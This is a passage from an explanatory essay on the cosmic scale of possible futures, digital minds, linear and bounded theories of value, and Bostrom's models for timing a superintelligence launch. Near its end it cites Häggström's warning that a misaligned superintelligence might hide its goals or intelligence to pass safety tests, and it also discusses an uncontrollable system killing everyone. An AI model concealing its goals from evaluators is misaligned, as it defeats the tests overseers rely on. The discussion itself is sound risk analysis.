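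Bostrom's figure for the brain's computing speed may be too high. Some researchers prefer 10¹⁵ operations per second, which would allow a hundred times as many minds. A much larger uncertainty is whether a simulated brain would feel anything. If it wouldn't, a hedonist should use the biological estimate, which is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁵. The biological estimate involves little energy use, because ten billion people at 10 kilowatts each would use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output.

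### How much of the universe people could reach

The supercluster is a tiny part of what people could reach in principle. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal sent from Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. He calls this region the affectable universe.

The region has an edge because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is accelerating. In the long run, distances will double about every 12 billion years. Imagine a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. In its first year, a light signal crosses one light year of the map. After distances have doubled, it crosses only half a light year of the map each year, and after another doubling only a quarter. The total is therefore finite. If the expansion already followed this pattern exactly, the total would be

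∫ 2^(−t/12) dt = 12 / ln 2 ≈ 17.3 billion light years

where *t* is in billions of years and runs from now to infinity. Ord's figure is slightly lower because space is now expanding faster, relative to its size, than it will later.

We can see much further than we can travel, because light from distant regions set out when they were closer. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The affectable part of it is

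(16.5 / 46.4)³ ≈ 4.5%

so people could never reach about 95% of the galaxies they can see. Another three or so pass out of reach each year. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the boundary at about the same place as Ord does, and *A Map of the Universe* had earlier put it slightly closer.

*A Map of the Universe* also estimates that the observable universe contains about 6 × 10²² stars. If 4.5% of them are within reach, that is 2.7 × 10²¹ stars, or 270 million times as many as in Bostrom's supercluster. His method would then give about 3 × 10⁴⁶ digital minds alive at once.

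Travellers would reach less of the universe than light could. A fleet that always moved at half the speed of light relative to the galaxies it passed would cover half the radius of the region light could reach, and so an eighth of the volume. Travellers who wanted to return home or send a message back could go no further than half that radius, however fast they travelled. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will cut off every group of galaxies from every other, and our descendants here will have only the Milky Way and its 54 companions. A civilisation that spread as far as possible would therefore break up into many societies that could never meet again.

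Ord's limits assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on the model. If the acceleration stopped, people might be able to reach much more of the universe.

### Minds that could feel more than people do

So far each digital mind has counted the same as a person. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom argue that some could be "super-beneficiaries", which get far more welfare than a human from the same resources. A digital mind might feel pleasures more intense than any nervous system can produce, or never get used to them. It might think thousands of times as fast as we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It could also be much larger than a human brain, since its owners could add hardware.

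Only some of these advantages would raise the limit on total welfare over all of history. A mind that runs a thousand times as fast does a thousand times as much computing each second, so it uses about as much energy as a thousand slower minds. Speed would let one individual experience a very long life in a short time, but it wouldn't increase the total amount of experience that a given amount of energy could produce. Greater intensity would raise total welfare if stronger feelings took no more computing than weaker ones, but nobody knows whether that is true.

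For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system that can have subjective experiences and has a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median estimate of the chance that one would exist was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050.

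Caviola and Saad then asked the experts to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that all digital minds together would have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years and a trillion within ten. A few experts expected this to take centuries.

The second forecast would take much more energy to fulfil than the first. One argument in the survey assumes that each mind needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. On current chips, that takes about 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses. A billion minds would need 0.1 terawatts, but a trillion would need 100 terawatts, five times humanity's present energy use. If chips became two hundred times as efficient, which Forethought thinks is possible with present technology, a trillion minds would need 0.5 terawatts.

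Experts also mentioned constraints that better chips wouldn't remove. Customers may have little use for machines that can feel, governments may ban them, and people may be reluctant to create a population whose interests outweigh their own. The nature of welfare could also be a constraint, because thinking faster wouldn't increase a mind's welfare if the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts by the clock.

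Most experts doubted that super-beneficiaries, minds with over a thousand times the human capacity for welfare, would soon account for much of digital welfare. The median forecast was 7.5% after ten years. Some experts thought that comparing capacities in this way had no clear meaning.

Digital minds with a large capacity for welfare would also have a large capacity for suffering. The experts leaned slightly towards expecting digital minds to have good lives, but about a fifth expected their welfare to be negative overall. Caviola and Saad warn that people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented in the survey, so its probabilities may be too high.

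### If value grows in proportion to resources

How much this matters depends on how the value of a future grows with its size. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The best argument for this view is that distant lives don't affect each other. A happy life in another galaxy should be worth as much as an equally happy life here, however many other happy lives there are.

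In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on or near Earth, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably consider this close to the best future anyone could hope for.

On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around a single star is almost worthless compared with what is possible. Suppose nobody could do anything better with a star than build such a utopia around it. With 2.7 × 10²¹ stars within reach, one such society would achieve about 4 × 10⁻²² of the maximum. Filling the whole Milky Way with them would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the maximum, since there are about 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe.

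Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some ways of using matter and energy to produce far more value than others, so even a vast civilization might fall far short of the best possible future. They mention a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such ratings are hard to interpret, but the range of intensity could be much wider in designed minds. If the best use of a star were a thousand times as valuable as using it to support a common-sense utopia, a universe full of such utopias would achieve 0.1% of the maximum value.

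The main objection to the linear view is that it leads to fanaticism. One example is a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. By the figures above, the gamble is worth 10⁻⁵ and the guarantee 4 × 10⁻²², so someone with a linear view should take the gamble. Nearly everyone else would think this insane. A defender can say that people underrate 10²¹ happy societies because they can't imagine them. That may explain some of the reaction, but probably not all of it.

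### If value has an upper bound

On a bounded view, value approaches a maximum as the future gets larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate such a view by giving common-sense utopia 80% of the maximum. A simple formula that does this is

V = R / (R + ¼)

where *R* is the number of common-sense utopias.

| Future | Value on the linear view | Value on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 4 × 10⁻²² | 0.80 |
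| Ten | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.98 |
| One around every star in the Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 |
| One around every star in reach | 1 | 1.00 |

In this case, an abundant Earth already achieves four fifths of the maximum possible value, and the rest of the universe adds only the last fifth. The guaranteed utopia is also better than the gamble, as most people would expect, and is 80,000 times as good.

The main objection is that nobody has found a satisfactory account of what the bound applies to. It could apply to the value of the whole universe, including the welfare of any aliens. But if the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much value as people could ever add, our contribution falls on a nearly straight part of the curve. Doubling our contribution would then almost exactly double the difference we made, so in practice the view would be linear again.

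This reply works only if there is a great deal of valuable life elsewhere. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites a finding that the universe is at least 7.7 times the size of the observable part, and so at least 170 times the size of the part we can affect. A region that large might contain no other civilisations, although the universe may be far larger than that, or even infinite.

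The bound could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask how to combine good things with bad ones. One method subtracts the bad from the good and then applies the curve to the result. Under this method, a future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million of equally intense misery is worth no more than extinction, because the two cancel out. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value to 0.80, which seems absurd.

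The other method applies the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtracts. Suppose people build utopias around every star in reach except one, where life is as bad as utopia is good. The good is worth 1 and the bad 0.80, which leaves 0.20. A single utopia with no misery anywhere would be worth 0.80, four times as much. People who put preventing suffering first may accept this, but it means that a large future has to be almost perfect to be good.

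These are serious problems, though they don't show that the linear view is right. Some people may reasonably trust their judgement about the gamble more than any formula. Others may doubt that one number can represent the value of a future.

Someone who is unsure which view is right could average them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, common-sense utopia scores almost zero on one view and 0.8 on two others, so with equal confidence in each, the average is about 0.53. They note that this assumes the best future is equally valuable on all three views. In the 1920s astronomers learned that the affectable universe was over a billion times as large as they had thought. Someone using this method should then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight in a choice about a fixed number of lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is absurd, and favour methods that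 give the linear view more influence.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a way to satisfy both the linear and the bounded view. If super-beneficiaries received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, someone with a linear view would get 99.99% of what they wanted. If the resources were all the stars in reach, ten billion humans would still have about 27 million stars each, which is more than enough on a bounded view. The compromise works only if people can make and keep such an agreement, and if nobody objects to what others do with their share.

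### Why abundance might not be enough

*No Easy Eutopia* belongs to *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and others. Its main claim is that a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could still miss most of the value it might have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one.

Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and many saw nothing wrong with it. Today farmers keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. Future people could make equally large mistakes without noticing. They might treat digital minds as property, or fill the galaxies with blissful machines even though friendship and knowledge also matter. They might ban the best experiences as unnatural, or let whoever arrives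 first claim the stars.

To show how much one mistake could matter, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of several factors:

V = x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄ × x₅

Each of the five factors, such as happiness, freedom or diversity, has a value between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is their product. If all five are at ½, the future achieves (½)⁵, or about 3%, of the maximum. A simple average would give 50%.

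| Five factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| All at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| All at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

If each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and none affects the others, a quarter of futures score above 0.034, and only about one in 1,300 is mostly great.

Multiplication is clearly right for some factors. On the total view, value is the number of people times their average welfare, so a future with a tenth of the possible population and the same average welfare has a tenth of the value. Multiplication is less obviously right for goods such as knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a person who has everything but is in chronic pain, and whose wellbeing might be closer to average than to the best. But if that person has close friends and interesting work, their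 life may still be much more than a tenth as good as a very good life.

The assumption that the factors are independent also makes a large difference. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better decisions about other things too. If all five factors always had the same value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average future would achieve 17% of the maximum instead of 3%. The share of mostly great futures would rise from 0.08% to 13%. The real factors are presumably somewhere between fully independent and always equal.

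The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures worse than extinction. If people spread suffering animals or mistreated digital minds across the galaxies, the future would have negative value, and a larger civilisation would make it worse. The post adds that with hundreds of factors the average future would be worth almost nothing. This is a weakness in the model, because nobody knows how many factors there are. Splitting happiness into pleasure and freedom from pain would turn five factors into six and halve the average without changing anything about the future.

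The model therefore gives no reliable estimate of how good the future will be. But it shows that a future could be excellent in most respects and still fall far short of the best possible one, if at least some important factors multiply together.

Even if few futures are mostly great, people may be able to aim for one of them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers design them. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the product of five random numbers that a great future is unlikely. One weakness of the comparison is that engineers can tell when an aircraft crashes, but people who had made a moral mistake might be satisfied with the result.

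A low score can also sound worse than it is. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value need not be barren. Our own world, even without its pain and cruelty, might score no higher. The people in common-sense utopia would be just as happy whether they had achieved 80% of the maximum value or a trillionth of it.

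### Whether there is a best state to reach

Deutsch would object to the idea of a maximum, because he thinks every solution reveals new problems and that values can keep improving. If he is right, any list we write today of what makes a future good would be badly incomplete. Someone writing such a list in 1500 would probably have left out religious freedom and the suffering of animals, and would have had no way to know that anything was missing.

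Physics gives some reason to think that a best possible future exists. If people can use only a finite amount of energy, they can erase only a finite number of bits, which limits how much new thinking they can ever do. For any fixed way of ranking futures, some possible future would then be at least as good as all the others. Deutsch could reply that no ranking should stay fixed, and that our physics may be wrong about the limit on energy. Even *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* leaves open the possibility that strong gravity lets life or information cross boundaries that now look impassable.

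Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree with Deutsch less than they seem to, because they are ranking whole futures, while he is denying that progress ends in a perfect state. The best future could be one in which people kept discovering better things to want. Moorhouse and MacAskill also think it could be catastrophic if the first generation with enough power made its own values permanent.

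## How estimates of the upside bear on when to build superintelligence

If superintelligence could greatly lengthen people's lives, then every year without it, people die whom it might have saved. But launching it too early could be far worse, since a system that nobody can control might kill everyone. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these dangers against each other. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient.

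Bostrom counts only what happens to people now alive, which he calls a person-affecting perspective, so his calculations exclude future generations and digital minds. He leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

### The break-even risk

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. A launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. If people can expect to live another *L₀* years without superintelligence and *L₁* years after a successful launch, launching raises life expectancy when

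(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀, or x < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets *L₀* at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For *L₁* he uses 1,400 years, the life expectancy if medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

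Small errors in these inputs barely change the break-even risk. The death rates he cites for young adults range from 0.05% to 0.08%, which would put it between 96.8% and 98%. His 40 years is probably slightly too low, since people who have reached 30 have already survived childhood, but even 50 years would give 96.4%. If treatments took 20 years to arrive after the launch, and people kept dying at the old rate in the meantime, the break-even risk would fall only to about 95%.

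A much lower ceiling on lifespan reduces the break-even risk. If people lived to 150, as Amodei suggests they might, a 40-year-old would have 110 years left and the break-even risk would be 64%. The break-even risk also falls if extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. The last column below assumes that the value of a remaining life grows with the square root of its length, so four times as many years are worth only twice as much.

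| Life expectancy after launch | Break-even risk if every year counts equally | Break-even risk if value grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 18% |
| 110 years | 64% | 40% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 83% |

The 33% and 97% are Bostrom's own results, and the other four figures are illustrations that use the same reasoning.

The break-even risk can stay high even if ageing probably can't be overcome. Suppose there is only a one in ten chance that a successful launch would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, and that otherwise it would change nothing. The average is still 176 years, mostly because of the small chance of a very long life, so the break-even risk is 77%. If the value of a life grows with the square root of its length, the same odds give a break-even risk of 33%.

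In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the simple model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

To include that option, Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. His formula for the best launch date amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

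p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here *m₀* is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m₁* is the yearly risk afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. At that threshold, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But during that year, about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so further delay gains nothing.

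The threshold is far below 97% because people who wait can have both the long life and a safer launch. In the model, the best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If safety progress is only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile, and an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 50%. The longest delays come from a high initial risk combined with fairly slow progress, since very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

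The same formula shows how the limit on lifespan affects the delay. The table assumes safety progress of 10% a year. Only the delays for a lifespan of 1,400 years appear in the paper.

| Life expectancy after launch | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 6.4% | 10.8 years | 19.5 years |
| 110 years | 12.2% | 4.7 years | 13.4 years |
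| 1,400 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Unlimited | 19.2% | 5 months | 9.1 years |

The best time to build superintelligence therefore depends a great deal on whether it could add decades or centuries to people's lives, but very little on whether it could add a thousand years or a million.

### Discounting, quality and diminishing value

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. First, he discounts the future by 3% a year, for people who care less about later years. Next, he assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life now. Finally, he gives extra life diminishing value, using a curve that is based on health economics studies and is milder than the square root. The waits below are his and again assume safety progress of 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from his formulas.

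| Model | Break-even risk, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting affects the break-even risk the most. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Even if nobody ever died after the launch, the break-even risk would be only about 45%. Doubling the quality of life raises it to 72%. For someone who discounts the future, how good life could become therefore matters more than whether it could last for many centuries.

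Most people have not considered how much they discount life in the year 2500, so it is hard to say which row describes them best. The recommended waits vary much less than the break-even risks, so they are a better guide to what the models imply.

### Moving quickly and then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can't yet study a full superintelligent system. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built one but before they deploy it widely, when researchers could examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work.

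In one of his scenarios, the system is ready now. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. It removes nearly half the risk in the first 1.3 years, but less than a quarter of what is left in the following five. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years if the risk starts at either 20% or 50%. It is under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

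Bostrom also models the case where people can speed up development. In a similar scenario, if the system would otherwise take five years to build and the initial risk is 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have been ready. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends heavily on the early burst of safety progress, and the rates are assumptions rather than measurements. If researchers could learn nearly as much from weaker systems, rushing to build the full one would gain less. The model also assumes that a finished system does no harm while people study it, and that its developers will stop when they should. Bostrom says that any company's lead over its rivals is now a few months. A company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead, so a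 pause that long would need its rivals' cooperation.

Bostrom lists many ways a government-imposed pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading company using its lead to pause, or to the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their data centres are idle. He says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

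With a fixed pause, people also can't act on what they learn while waiting. In another model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Researchers test the system repeatedly, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Passing one test at the start would lower the average to about 20%, and failing it would raise the average to about 80%. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

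Real tests might be less informative. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend may hide those goals or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, a run of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### Objections that depend on where the limits lie

Several readers in the forum discussion objected that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. If so, people could wait for a safer launch without giving up their chance of a long life. One reader complained that the paper treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

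Under the threshold formula, if ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 110 years, people should launch only when the risk had fallen to 7.3% instead of 18.6%. If the risk started at 20%, they should wait about nine and a half years instead of eight months. Bostrom accepts that better medicine can justify a longer wait. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would be about the same as in less than ten years at today's death rates.

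A reply in the same discussion, apparently by Bostrom, agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch but says progress has so far been slow. The experiments on ageing support this for now, since no drug has slowed ageing in people by nearly the required amount. The reply also suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research. That possibility supports a pause after such AI exists, but it also weakens the claim that people need superintelligence to live much longer.

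Readers also questioned the figure of 1,400 years. One suspected that Bostrom had chosen it to make the results look interesting, since a billion years would favour an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom conceded that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy rises even at high levels of risk, but added that in the fuller models even a billion years would not always favour launching at once. He is right, because both discounting and the option of waiting limit how much a longer life can change the answer. The objection is stronger for smaller numbers, because if superintelligence could add only 20 years, the justified risk would be much lower and the wait much longer.

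Most people might never receive the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. Institutions rather than biology would set this limit, and an average can obscure it. If one person in ten received the treatment, the break-even risk for the average person would still be 77%, although the other nine would be risking their lives without benefiting.

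The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. One critic argued that a small group might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The possibility of a fate worse than death would lower the acceptable risk, by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad that fate is. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make misalignment less harmful than it is in the models.

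### Objections about who counts and who decides

The most common criticism is the moral objection that if everyone dies, all future generations are lost too, and on some views their lives matter far more than the lives of people today. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work showed that even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk of extinction. In the discussion, he said that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth examining separately, though he would not argue that it is correct.

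Häggström finds this defence inadequate. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first, when the other analysis may come too late. Critics in the discussion add that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them. Both complaints are fair, since a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily forget that human extinction, unlike a patient's death, would also prevent future generations from existing.

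Even a modest concern for future people lengthens the recommended wait. One reader used the basic model to calculate how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years. Their life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Better knowledge of the limits on lifespan could raise or lower estimates of this sacrifice, but it wouldn't settle whether people should make it.

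A separate problem is that launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused, whereas a surgical patient consents to it. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but developers should at least have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also objects that the models mostly reduce people's preferences to concern for their own wellbeing.

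Bostrom replied to a similar objection in the forum discussion that a patient can benefit from an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. Likewise, people can study the consequences of a launch regardless of who should decide whether to go ahead. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not settle who may act on the result.

People would also disagree because they have different amounts to lose. Suppose an 80-year-old can expect nine more years and a 20-year-old 60, and a successful launch would give each of them 1,400. In the model, with safety progress of 10% a year, the 80-year-old does best to launch once the risk falls to 51%, and the 20-year-old does best to wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He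 rejects the opposite view, that someone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life, because old age would be very different if people could recover their health. Even if everyone agreed on the risk and on how long people could live, they would still have to decide whether the old should be allowed to expose the young to danger, or the young to make the old wait.
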